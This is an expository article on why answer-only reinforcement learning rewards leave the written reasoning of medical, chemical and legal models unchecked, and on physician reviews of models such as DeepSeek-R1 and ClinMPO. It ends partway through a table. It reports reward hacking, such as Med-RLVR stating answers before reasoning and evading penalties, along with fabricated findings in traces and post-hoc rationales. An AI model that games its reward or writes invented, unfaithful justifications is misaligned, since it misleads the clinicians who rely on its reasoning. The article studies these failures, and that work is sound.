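# Expert review of the written reasoning of medical, chemical and legal AI models trained by reinforcement learning

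## Why a reward for correct answers leaves the written reasoning unchecked

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question. The trace usually appears between a pair of "think" tags, followed by the final answer. Developers have built such models for medicine, chemistry and law, where users tend to want the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. A physician can check the trace against the patient's chart, a chemist against the molecule, and a lawyer against the statute. But many of these models learned to write their traces from a training signal that does not depend on what the traces contain.

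Training usually starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example texts, here worked solutions to problems. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model answers questions that have a known answer, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning, often followed by reinforcement learning, as the standard route for medical models.

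In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a medical model of the same name from the company TachyHealth. They fine-tuned a general 32-billion-parameter model on 107,033 synthetic examples of clinical reasoning and 32,682 medical questions with step-by-step explanations, then ran reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. The rewards they list covered the correct answer, the required format, response length and repeated phrases. None of these checks whether a medical statement in the written reasoning is true.

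An answer-only reward, the simplest kind, depends on the final answer and sometimes the format. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For R1-Zero, a first version of that model, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the use of the required tags. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It also avoided using a neural network as the grader, having found that a model in training tends to exploit one. A program can easily and reliably compare an answer with a key, including on medical exam questions with lettered options, but a page of argument is harder to grade. The finished R1 did receive some reward for its reasoning traces, for keeping to one language and, late in training, for harmlessness, but neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was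 right.

### Four responses to one question

Many of these models learn by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method draws several responses to the same question, scores each, and compares each score with the average of the group. The result is the response's advantage:

advantage of response *i* = (reward of response *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

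A positive advantage makes the response more probable in future, a negative one less.

Take an exam question that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MED-RLVR*, used in training a medical model. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has burning on urination. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. Which treatment is best? The exam's key gives nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic. Suppose a model produces these four responses:

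| Reasoning in the trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever and no kidney tenderness, so a bladder infection; nitrofurantoin suits one at this stage of pregnancy | Nitrofurantoin | 1 | +1 |
| The urine culture grew bacteria resistant to ampicillin, so nitrofurantoin | Nitrofurantoin | 1 | +1 |
| Ciprofloxacin works well against urinary infections | Ciprofloxacin | 0 | −1 |
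| The infection has reached the kidneys, so she needs ceftriaxone | Ceftriaxone | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, and because every reward differs from it by 0.5, the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The second trace refers to a urine culture that the case doesn't mention. This is a fabricated claim, a statement about something found neither in the input nor in any relevant reference, yet the trace receives the same +1 as the first. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of the whole response, so the sentence about the culture gets the same +1 as the name of the drug. That version also divides by the length of the response, so if the trace with the fabricated claim is the shorter of the two, each of its tokens has more weight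 in the update.

A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare, even if its reasoning is unsound. Had the second response been the only correct one, its advantage would have been √3, about 1.73. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a correct response's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right responses in its group. A lone correct response among 16 therefore gets 3.87, whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a group of 16 guesses contains four correct answers on average. Wang and colleagues tested mathematics and web-search tasks, but the same formula applies to a medical exam.

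When every response in a group is correct, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that group. *Agon* (2026), which proposes having rival models compete on their reasoning, notes that training drops such groups.

The tie between the first two responses is an instance of something general. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, an audit of chemistry models, write the expected reward as

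*J* = E[*r*(*A*, *y*)]

where *A* is the model's answer, *y* the reference answer and *r* the score for the match between them. The trace does not appear in the formula. So two models that give the same answers equally often to each question earn the same expected reward, even if one writes impeccable traces and the other makes up a laboratory result every time. This follows from the definition and needs no experiment. It holds for any reinforcement learning method with an answer-only reward. Telling the two models apart takes a reasoning reward, a training signal that also scores the content of the trace.

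### How answers shape traces indirectly

Answer-only training can still discourage bad reasoning, because the model writes its trace first and generates the answer with the trace in view. Reasoning that tends to lead to right answers will receive more positive advantages than reasoning that tends to lead to wrong ones. In the table, the trace with the imagined kidney infection led to the wrong drug, so training made that trace less likely. Errors of this sort seem common. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined traces with wrong final answers from a GRPO run and found that early mistakes typically carried through to the end.

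Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the point into a theorem. Let α be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed trace, *p* the share of traces that are sound, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large enough group, the average advantage is

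- for sound traces, (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ
- for flawed traces, −*p*(α − β)/σ

If sound traces reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones (α exceeds β), sound traces gain on average and flawed ones lose. For example, if half the traces are sound, and sound ones succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 60%, their average advantages are +0.35 and −0.35, a reasonable push toward sound reasoning. If flawed traces instead succeed 85% of the time, because the model has partly memorized the answer or the wrong options are easy to rule out, the averages shrink to about +0.08 and −0.08. If both kinds succeed equally often, the push disappears. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning that still reaches the right answer.

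The dispute over answer-only rewards depends largely on how often flawed reasoning ends in the right answer. The experiments of Wen and colleagues, all in mathematics, give some support to both sides. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training. But on the easier training questions, the model came to answer almost everything correctly while a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Training could then do little to correct that reasoning, because a group of answers that are all correct provides no training signal. LLM judges graded the reasoning in place of human experts, though the researchers checked some of the verdicts by hand.

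### Whether a trace is true, whether it supports the answer, and whether the model used it

"Flawed" covers several faults, and the pregnant patient is enough to separate them.

A trace is factually correct if its claims are true of the case, molecule or law in question. It supports the answer if those claims, supposing they were true, would justify it. The invented urine culture is factually incorrect, but it would give the answer some support if it were real, since resistance to ampicillin is a fair reason to prefer another drug. A trace that reads "her oxygen saturation is 98%, so nitrofurantoin" takes its figure correctly from the case but doesn't support the answer, because oxygen saturation has no bearing on the choice of antibiotic.

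Written reasoning is causally faithful if the stated reasons influenced the answer. The first trace in the table is true and supports the drug, but a model that wrote it may have chosen nitrofurantoin on reading the words "pregnant" and "burning", because these words and the drug's name often occur together in its training texts. It would have written the paragraph about fever and kidney tenderness afterwards, as a post-hoc rationale, which is a justification for an answer reached some other way.

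An expert with the case and the reference books to hand can judge by reading whether the written reasoning is true and whether it supports the answer, but not whether it reflects how the model reached that answer. Before reasoning models existed, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished explanations that are convincing from explanations that are faithful to the model's actual process. They argue that human judgement measures only how convincing an explanation is, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation, and takes it for the model's actual grounds. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Expert reviewers can look up facts as well as report whether they feel convinced,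 but this helps them check only truth and support, not causal faithfulness.

Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed, a medical model, with a reward of 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise, and found that it wrote its reasoning in numbered steps. They took these steps as offering insight into the model's decision-making. Numbered steps make the reasoning easier to read, but they aren't evidence that the model used them to reach its answer. By contrast, *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a medical model to ground its statements in evidence, distinguishes grounding from causal faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning actually led to the answer, and claims only to enforce grounding.

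To check causal faithfulness, reviewers need a perturbation test, in which they change part of the input or the trace and see whether the answer changes. If they add a fever and flank pain to the pregnant woman's case and the model still picks nitrofurantoin, the absence of those signs was probably not why it chose the drug.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran a test of this kind on a small general model. They cut each reasoning trace off after every token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far the probability of its eventual answer was from the probability with the full trace. If the first few words give the same probability as the whole trace, the rest contributed nothing to the answer. A second measure came closer to testing whether the reasoning supports the answer. They deleted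 the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without, to see whether it reached the same answer both times.

After answer-only training on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, the first measure fell on 19 and the second on 17. Where both ended up low, a model that answered without a trace learned the task about as well, which suggests that the trace was not contributing to the answers. On the remaining tasks, the measures held steady or rose. A little supervised fine-tuning on worked examples beforehand raised both measures considerably on some of the worst tasks. The tasks were not medical or legal. The method also tests the trace as a whole, so an experimenter has to alter a particular claim to find out whether it mattered.

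### Right answers with flawed reasoning

An expert reading a model's response can judge whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning is sound, which gives four combinations. Reasoning is "sound" here if its claims are true and support the answer given. Causal faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning actually led the model to its answer, would need a separate table.

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning flawed |
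|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Signs point to a bladder infection, so nitrofurantoin | An invented culture result, so nitrofurantoin |
| **Answer wrong** | True and relevant points in favour of ampicillin, where the exam's key prefers nitrofurantoin | An imagined kidney infection, so ceftriaxone |

An accuracy score counts every correct answer, whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. Two medical models can both score 90% even if one reasons soundly throughout and the other invents test results in half its correct answers. Answer-only training would also have given them the same reward, so someone has to read their written reasoning to tell them apart.

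Correct answers with flawed reasoning, the top right cell, can be very common. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic problems with GRPO, rewarding only the answer and the format. Correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, while sound reasoning, as judged by a GPT model, rose from 9.0% to 21.97%. If both percentages count the same responses, at least 69% of the trained model's responses combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning, up from at least 37% before training. The rate of sound reasoning more than doubled, which is consistent with the theorem of Wen and colleagues, but accuracy rose by more percentage points, so the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning still grew. These figures do not carry over to medicine, because an LLM judge may be too strict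 or too lenient and formal logic requires more rigor than a clinical argument.

Adly and colleagues also found that their medical model, Gazal-R1, could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning during training. They blame a reward that treats every path to a correct answer as equivalent, though they did not quantify the problem themselves.

A correct answer is enough for a single exam question, but a medical model's reasoning also has to work for the next patient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medication decision that depends on first checking kidney function, allergies and other drugs. A score for the final decision alone can reward a procedure that skips those checks and fails when the case changes.

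### Med-RLVR

An early medical experiment shows what can happen to traces when nothing rewards their content. In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The model never saw worked solutions. It received 1 for the correct option letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format. The training used proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm related to GRPO that trains a second network to estimate expected reward instead of averaging over a group. The worked group example above therefore does not describe the model's updates exactly, but here too the reward did not depend on the content of the trace.

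Med-RLVR succeeded by the usual measure, accuracy. On MedQA it was as accurate as a version of the same model fine-tuned on the answers, and on 818 health questions from a different benchmark it was about 8 percentage points more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues divide the changes in the traces during training into six stages. In the first, the model ignored the required format. In the second, it adopted the format but was wordy, and in the third it became concise. In the fourth, the traces became much shorter, and the model began to state the answer at the start of its thinking, with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C", and explain it afterwards. In the fifth, it put step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag, outside the space meant for it. In the sixth, the reasoning moved back inside in shorter form, though some traces still gave the answer first.

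Zhang and colleagues call the fourth stage reward hacking. The term fits what they wanted from the model better than what they rewarded, since the reward never required reasoning before the answer. When they penalised early answers, the model used other wordings to reveal the answer early. A variant of the reward that penalised wrong answers made this habit more common. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model, and suspected that the short list of answer options caused the habit, because nobody had reported it in mathematics or programming.

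An answer-first trace is one of the few from which a reader can learn something about what caused the answer. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows "The correct answer is C" cannot have produced that sentence. At most, it could have led the model to give a different final answer.

The six stages describe the form of the traces. Zhang and colleagues did not score whether the traces were true, but they printed samples, two of which concern the same patient, a 65-year-old man with acute chest pain, hypertension and asthma who needs a drug in addition to aspirin. In the third-stage trace, the model recommends beta-blockers and then rejects propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice", without mentioning the asthma, the obvious reason to avoid propranolol. In the tidier sixth-stage trace, the model notes an acute coronary syndrome and an ejection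 fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 58%, concludes that these suggest antiplatelet therapy, and picks clopidogrel. The coronary syndrome is a reason to give clopidogrel, but an ejection fraction of 58% is normal and adds nothing to the case for the drug.

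## Physicians read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on medical exam questions

Reading a model's medical reasoning closely takes medical training and a lot of time, and by 2025 few people had done it. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, found remarkably few studies of how the models reason rather than how often they are right. One early exception examined DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its training included no check on whether its reasoning was true.

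Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, tested R1 on 100 random questions from MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions also used to train Med-RLVR. R1's answer matched the key on 93 of them. Akbar, a practising medical professional, analysed the reasoning, while the other two examined the model's performance and looked for signs of human cognitive biases. For each wrong answer, they split R1's reasoning into decisions about diagnosis and treatment and compared these with good medical practice.

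| Question | Answer in the key | R1's answer | Main fault they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, 3 weeks, vomiting bile | Pancreas formed abnormally | Duodenum failed to open | Fixed on the textbook cause |
| Woman, 58, respiratory failure after surgery | Blood clots | Pulmonary hypertension | Took scarring of the artery for the cause |
| Man, 68, leg pain | Heparin | Surgery to remove the clot | Skipped a treatment step |
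| Woman, 48, blistering rash (porphyria) | Drawing blood | Hydroxychloroquine | Read too much into a normal iron test |
| Properties of an enzyme | Low Km, low Vmax | Low Km, high Vmax | Confused two related enzymes |
| Infant, 5 weeks, heart murmur | Indomethacin | Surgery | Ruled out the drug on age alone |
| Woman, 53, flushing from niacin | Ibuprofen | Switch to fenofibrate | Dropped the drug instead of treating its side effect |

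Moëll and colleagues call the first fault anchoring, which means settling on an early diagnosis and giving too little weight to later evidence. They count two errors in treatment protocol and one each of five other types. We can't tell from so few cases which type is most common.

### A threatened leg

The man with leg pain is the clearest of the seven. As Moëll and colleagues describe it, R1's reasoning ran roughly as follows.

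1. The leg has suddenly lost its blood supply (acute limb ischaemia).
2. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, so a clot has probably travelled to the leg.
3. On the Rutherford scale, which grades how badly a limb is threatened, he needs urgent treatment.
4. The choice is between surgery and thrombolysis, meaning drugs that dissolve clots. Thrombolysis is contraindicated when the clot has travelled from elsewhere.
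5. Surgery should therefore remove the clot.

The first three steps are correct. The claim about thrombolysis in the fourth is false, according to the review, but R1 got the question wrong because it left out heparin. The question asked for the next step, which is to give heparin to stop the clot from growing while the surgeons prepare. R1 argued well for the operation, but the patient would need that later. Moëll and colleagues rate the omission as high risk because the patient could lose the leg within hours if the clot grows.

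The false claim about thrombolysis may have led R1 to choose surgery by ruling out an alternative, or R1 may have chosen surgery anyway. Only a perturbation test on that sentence could show which, and Moëll and colleagues report none.

The case of the vomiting newborn is odder, because R1's trace settled on the correct option, A, but the model then answered B. So in this one case the trace's conclusion did not determine the answer. Moëll and colleagues conclude that a clinician should see both, since the trace would have pointed to the right diagnosis. They also argue that visible reasoning helps to open the "black box" of a language model, but this mismatch is evidence against relying on the trace for that. They label the error as anchoring, but anchoring on the wrong option doesn't explain the error if the trace reached the right one.

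The review has other slips. Moëll and colleagues fault R1 for giving the enzyme hexokinase a high Vmax (maximum rate), but elsewhere they describe it that way themselves. According to the answer key, blood clots caused the 58-year-old's illness, but in discussing the harm they name vasculitis (inflammation of the blood vessels). A second medical reader might have caught these slips, and Moëll and colleagues acknowledge that having only one is a limitation.

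### Long traces and wrong answers

R1's traces averaged 3,648 characters when the answer was right and 8,118 when it was wrong. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), even with only seven wrong answers. Moëll and colleagues suggest trusting traces under about 5,000 characters more than longer ones, and rerunning the longer ones with a note that the reasoning is probably incorrect.

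Length may reflect difficulty, since hard questions can lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, tested R1 on 37 questions that another model had missed. Its reasoning averaged 11,055 characters, well above the average for its wrong answers in the earlier study. In a separate experiment, they found no significant correlation between length and accuracy in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. That model got only 57% of MedQA questions right, so the result doesn't refute the finding for R1 itself, but it suggests that a 5,000-character rule needs retesting on each new model.

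Even where the rule works, it predicts whether the answer is wrong, not whether the reasoning is sound.

### What the 93 correct answers might contain

Moëll and colleagues report that the reasoning behind R1's correct answers was sound. They don't say how many correct traces were examined or how they were judged, and the clinician's review in their protocol covers only errors. One of the four correct cases they describe is the pregnant woman with burning on urination from Med-RLVR's training questions. R1 chose nitrofurantoin after rejecting ampicillin because resistance to it is common, ceftriaxone because it is too broad for a simple bladder infection, and doxycycline because it is unsafe in pregnancy. The reviewers complained only that R1 spent time on a drug that was not needed and could have been more concise.

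This is good reasoning, but four examples can't support a claim about all 93 correct answers. If half of those answers had flawed reasoning, four traces picked at random would still all be sound about 6% of the time, and these four may have been chosen as illustrations. If a clinician had read all 93 traces and found no serious flaw, a true rate of serious flaws much above 3% would have been unlikely.

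Reviewing only wrong answers cannot reveal flawed reasoning behind correct ones. If R1 had invented a finding in 40 of its 93 correct answers, the seven wrong answers would look the same. Reviewers also cannot infer the flaws in correct answers from the errors in wrong ones, because a flaw that leaves an answer right is likely to differ from one that makes it wrong.

The case of the man with the threatened leg shows how arbitrary it can be to sort reasoning traces by whether the final answer was correct. If heparin had not been among the options, R1 could have written the same trace, with the same false statement about thrombolysis and the same missing step, and its choice of surgery would have been counted among the 93 correct answers. Moëll and colleagues knew this happens, since they cite an earlier study of rheumatoid arthritis in which models made correct predictions with faulty reasoning.

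Moëll and colleagues also gave the seven questions DeepSeek-R1 missed to ChatGPT-4o in May 2025, asking it to reason inside tags before answering. A physician scored its reasoning on how it framed the problem, whether its list of possible diagnoses rested on the biology of disease, and whether it followed guidelines. The reasoning passed on all three for the six questions ChatGPT-4o answered correctly and failed for the one it got wrong. This review did cover reasoning behind correct answers, but only six of them.

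### Faulty questions among o1's errors

Some of a model's wrong answers may come from flawed exam questions. In January 2025, Liu, Liu and Wright tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on all 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set, and it missed 63. They traced each missed question to its original question bank. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, and 12 had ambiguous wording that the question bank has since corrected. These 26 questions make up 41% of the apparent errors.

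One ambiguous question describes a 3-month-old with a heart murmur and difficulty feeding. The answer key gives a chromosome deletion, but the original wording also allowed fetal alcohol syndrome. The question bank later added that the baby's muscles cramp when someone takes her blood pressure, which makes the deletion the clear answer. A reviewer who relied on the key for the original question would look for a flaw in reasoning that might have been sound. Moëll and colleagues checked R1's answers against the MedQA key and do not report auditing the questions for such faults. If the same share of their seven errors came from faulty questions, that would be about three, but seven errors are too few to expect the share to hold.

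Two of the researchers, one of them a physician, used the remaining 37 errors to develop a classification. They read the reasoning in batches of five, noted the errors independently, and then agreed on categories. For o1, they counted 11 errors in weighing clinical information, 11 in treatment decisions, 9 in diagnostic reasoning and 6 in ethics or statistics. In one lung cancer case, o1 focused on the patient's asbestos exposure and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking.

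R1 answered 14 of these 37 questions correctly (38%). That isn't a fair measure of its ability, because the researchers chose questions that o1 had failed. Of R1's 23 errors, 8 were in treatment decisions and 8 in diagnostic reasoning. Four of the seven errors in the earlier study also involved treatment, so the two reviews partly agree on where R1 went wrong.

The reviewers probably read an explanation that o1 wrote on request, not its original reasoning trace. OpenAI kept that trace hidden, as Moëll and colleagues point out, and Liu, Liu and Wright prompted the model to produce reasoning along with its answer. Such an explanation may differ from the hidden reasoning that preceded it.

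They also acknowledge that their classification misses "silent failures", correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning. The audit of the questions also leaves out correct answers, because it covered only the questions o1 missed. Some of the 1,210 questions o1 got right may also lack a necessary figure. A correct answer to such a question would deserve a close look, since the case doesn't contain enough information to justify it. The written reasoning is unlikely to reveal the problem. On the 26 faulty questions, no response from o1 or the later o3-mini mentioned that something was missing or unclear. Responses from a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 did so on six.

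### Eleven doctors and a multilingual model

In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) worked with a larger group of medical readers. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B, a small general model from 2025, on worked solutions in English, Italian and Spanish, without adding any reinforcement learning. A larger model had been given the correct answers before writing the solutions, so they were post-hoc rationales by design.

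Two doctors first read 20 incorrect answers to see what had gone wrong. Their comments led to three questions: does the response use the relevant facts of the case, does it contain errors of medical knowledge, and does it contain errors of logic? Eleven doctors then used these questions to review 75 more reasoning traces, with one doctor assigned to each.

Two of the printed examples show the difference between a false claim and an unsupported conclusion. In the first, a man has a rash, inflamed joints, red eyes and sores on the penis after risky sexual contact. The model rejected the correct diagnosis, Reiter's syndrome, reasoning that it doesn't usually cause such a rash or sores. Both are classic signs of it. In the second, a child's blood tests show hepatitis B. The model mentioned the inactive carrier phase in its reasoning but then chose "chronic infection" over the more specific "asymptomatic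 carrier", the answer in the key.

Both answers were wrong. Ferrazzi and colleagues describe the whole exercise as an analysis of questions the model continued to fail, and they report no separate result for traces with correct answers. Using 11 doctors instead of one therefore doesn't fill the gap in evidence about those traces.

### Scoring every step with software

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, scored reasoning whether or not the answer was right. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, contains 1,453 cases taken from published case reports. They tested five models released between November 2024 and January 2025, R1 among them. Software did the scoring, in the form of a system built on GPT-4o. It splits the reasoning into steps, sets aside those that only repeat or cite something or are irrelevant, and searches the web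 to check the rest. Two of its measures matter most here:

- factuality = factually correct steps / steps that contribute to the reasoning
- completeness = steps from the published case report that the model also gave / all steps in the case report

Four human evaluators checked samples of 100 cases and agreed with the software on 99% of its factuality judgements and 90% of its completeness judgements. Qiu and colleagues do not describe these evaluators as physicians.

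Nearly 90% of the reasoning steps were factually correct. When the models diagnosed from full test results, the share ranged from 84% for Alibaba's QwQ to 98% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It fell for most models when the test results were incomplete. The models mostly included between 70% and 80% of the steps recorded by the physicians who wrote up the cases. Some of the omissions may be harmless, since a model can reach a diagnosis through different reasoning.

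A score per step is hard to convert into a score per trace. If 90% of steps are correct and every trace has ten steps, the false steps could all be in one trace out of ten, or every trace could contain one. If errors are independent, about 35% of traces have none. The averages also combine right and wrong diagnoses, so they don't give the share of correct answers whose reasoning includes a false step.

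The software could also miss the kind of fabrication that matters most in a patient's case. Qiu and colleagues define the factuality check as comparing a step with search results, not with the patient's record, so it could miss an invented urine culture because no web page would contradict it. R1 adds a complication because it gave reasoning in both its thinking and its final response. The charts comparing the models use the version in the response, while the detailed tables score both.

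A model's statements about treatment can be true without justifying its answer. Most models scored above 95% for factuality when planning treatment, yet only 30.5% of R1's recommendations counted as correct, and the best model did barely better. The grading may explain part of the shortfall, because it relied on the treatment in the case report and a web search, and several treatments can be reasonable for the same patient.

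## Three clinicians compare a psychiatry model before and after training

A larger review from 2026 covered the reasoning behind right answers as well as wrong ones, while the physicians in the earlier reviews mostly read reasoning behind wrong answers. It tested ClinMPO, a method for training psychiatry models that was developed at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shandong University and other institutions. Three clinicians scored the reasoning in 521 pairs of responses to psychiatric exam questions, with one response in each pair written before training and the other after. ClinMPO replaces an answer-only reward with a reasoning reward, so the review also gives some evidence on whether such a reward improves what a model writes.

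The researchers trained four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on the same 7,112 questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The clinicians reviewed only the largest model.

### A rubric as the reward

Five psychiatry experts wrote the rubric on which the reward was based. The last column of the table shows how well the three clinicians agreed when they later applied it, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

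| Item | Points | Agreement among clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or mechanism of the illness | 0 or 2 | 0.73 |
| Symptoms | 0 or 2 | 0.63 |
| Examination and test findings | 0 or 2 | 0.79 |
| Comparison with other possible diagnoses | 0 or 2 | 0.89 |
| Treatment plan | 0 or 2 | 0.77 |
| Clarity and concision | −1 or +1 | 0.87 |
| Organization and logic | −1 or +1 | 0.91 |

The first five items add up to a clinical accuracy score from 0 to 10, and mostly cover whether the reasoning is factually correct. Under organization and logic, a response loses points if its conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning, but also if it is badly ordered. No item covers causal faithfulness.

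A response scores 0 on a clinical item whether it makes an error or omits the item, so an invented test result scores no lower than an omitted one. (An earlier version of the rubric deducted 2 points for an error and gave 0 for an omission.) A higher clinical score can therefore mean that a model makes fewer false statements or leaves less out, and the total doesn't distinguish the two.

Experts could not score every response during training, so the researchers built a reward model, ClinRM, to do it. They collected 4,474 psychiatry publications from 2020 to 2025, including guidelines, trials and case reports, and GPT-5 turned the findings into multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations. The researchers then generated versions of the explanations altered to target particular rubric items, for example by giving the wrong mechanism or muddling the structure. This gave 18,569 question–answer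 pairs, each with a score for every item. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on these pairs to write out the scores for a response, given the question, its options and the correct answer.

Five clinical experts checked 1,857 of the 18,569 training examples and found 83% acceptable. If the rest were similar, about 3,100 examples in the full set were unacceptable. The planted errors may also differ from those a model makes by itself, so a grader trained to spot a swapped mechanism in GPT-5's prose might miss a subtler mistake in Qwen's.

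### How the scores enter GRPO

ClinMPO keeps the GRPO formula and replaces the reward for a correct answer with the rubric total, which runs from −2 to 12. If four responses to one question all choose the right option, an answer-only reward gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The rubric lets training favour the better reasoning among them. If they score 12, 10, 8 and 6, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

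Such ties were probably common, because the training questions were easy. The researchers gave 8,849 questions to 13 language models and kept for training the questions that at least nine of the models answered correctly. Qwen3-8B was one of the 13 and must have answered roughly nine in ten of the training questions correctly before training.

There is no separate reward for the right answer. ClinRM is given the answer key, so it can give a lower score to reasoning that leads to another option, but a response with the wrong answer can still get points for symptoms, findings and style.

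### What the clinicians found

The 521 questions were a random 30% of a test set that neither the models nor ClinRM had trained on. The clinicians worked independently, without knowing which model had written which response, and they had the answer key. The researchers averaged the three scores for each response. Clinical errors, omissions included, changed as follows from the base model to the trained one:

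- they fell in 48.94% of pairs (255)
- they stayed level in 28.79% (150)
- they rose in 22.27% (116)

Improvements outnumbered deteriorations by more than two to one, a far larger difference than chance would produce in a sample of this size. Ratings of clarity and organization also improved. Still, the trained model's reasoning was clinically worse on more than a fifth of the questions.

The gain was largest when the answer went from wrong to right. Clinical accuracy rose by 2.18 points on average in those cases, compared with 0.42 when the answer was wrong both before and after training. On the rubric's 10-point scale, 2.18 points is about one more correct item per response, and 0.42 is about one more in every five responses.

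The 2.18 is hard to interpret because part of the rubric scores the answer itself. If a question asks for the best treatment and the model switches to the right one, the treatment item can go from 0 to 2 even if the rest of the reasoning is unchanged. Scores would likewise fall where training turned a right answer into a wrong one. The smaller figure is better evidence that the reasoning improved, since a change from a wrong answer to a right one can't explain it.

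The pairs in which both models were right matter most for studying flawed reasoning behind correct answers, but the overall result reveals little about them because they were a minority. The base model answered only 491 of the 1,737 test questions correctly (28%), so both models can have been right on at most 28%, or about 147 pairs in a random sample of 521. All 255 improvements could have been in the other pairs without changing the headline percentages. Questions that both models got wrong were the largest group in the test set, at 684 or more.

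Accuracy was this low because the test set consisted of the questions that at most eight of the 13 models had answered correctly. Three hundred medical students who had studied psychiatry averaged 31% on it. Selecting questions that models get wrong tends to pick out those with faulty answer keys, as Liu, Liu and Wright found among o1's errors on MedQA. Experts had reviewed a random 30% of the questions before the split, but any remaining faulty keys would be concentrated in the test set, where they could mislead the clinicians too.

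The three clinicians agreed well, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.91. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) reports a coefficient of only 0.20 for two clinicians judging whether a maternal and child health model's traces were acceptable. Specific items are easier to agree on than overall acceptability. The shared answer key probably helped too, but it could also lead all three clinicians to make the same mistake.

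### A hesitant trace

One test question concerns a therapist who feels hostile towards a client because she reminds him of the wife he is divorcing, a reaction psychologists call countertransference. The correct option is to consult another psychologist about whether to keep seeing her. The base model alternated between seeking personal therapy and continuing to treat the client, wrote that it was torn, and chose personal therapy. It also wrote that the options did not include supervision, although the first option was to consult a colleague. The trained model named the problem, compared the options and chose the consultation.

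In their notes on the base model's trace, the clinicians identify a real error, the misread option. They also treat the trace's wavering as a fault, and one note describes it as a sign of "internal hesitation", which a reader can't establish from the trace.

The rubric, too, deducts points for repeatedly revisiting the same options. This improves the prose, but visible doubt can be useful to a reader. Moëll and colleagues, for instance, proposed treating unusually long traces from DeepSeek-R1 as a warning. A model trained to be brief and direct may give readers less warning when it is wrong, and ClinMPO's 8-billion-parameter model still answered 68% of the test questions incorrectly.

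The difference in style also weakens the blinding, because a clinician who had read a few dozen pairs could probably tell the rambling model from the concise one even with the labels hidden.

### Concision is easier to reward than accuracy

The researchers used the same 521 pairs to check ClinRM against the clinicians. For each pair, they compared the response most clinicians preferred with the one ClinRM scored higher, leaving out pairs where either side had no preference.

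| Dimension | Pairs where both had a preference | Same preference |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 205 | 71.7% |
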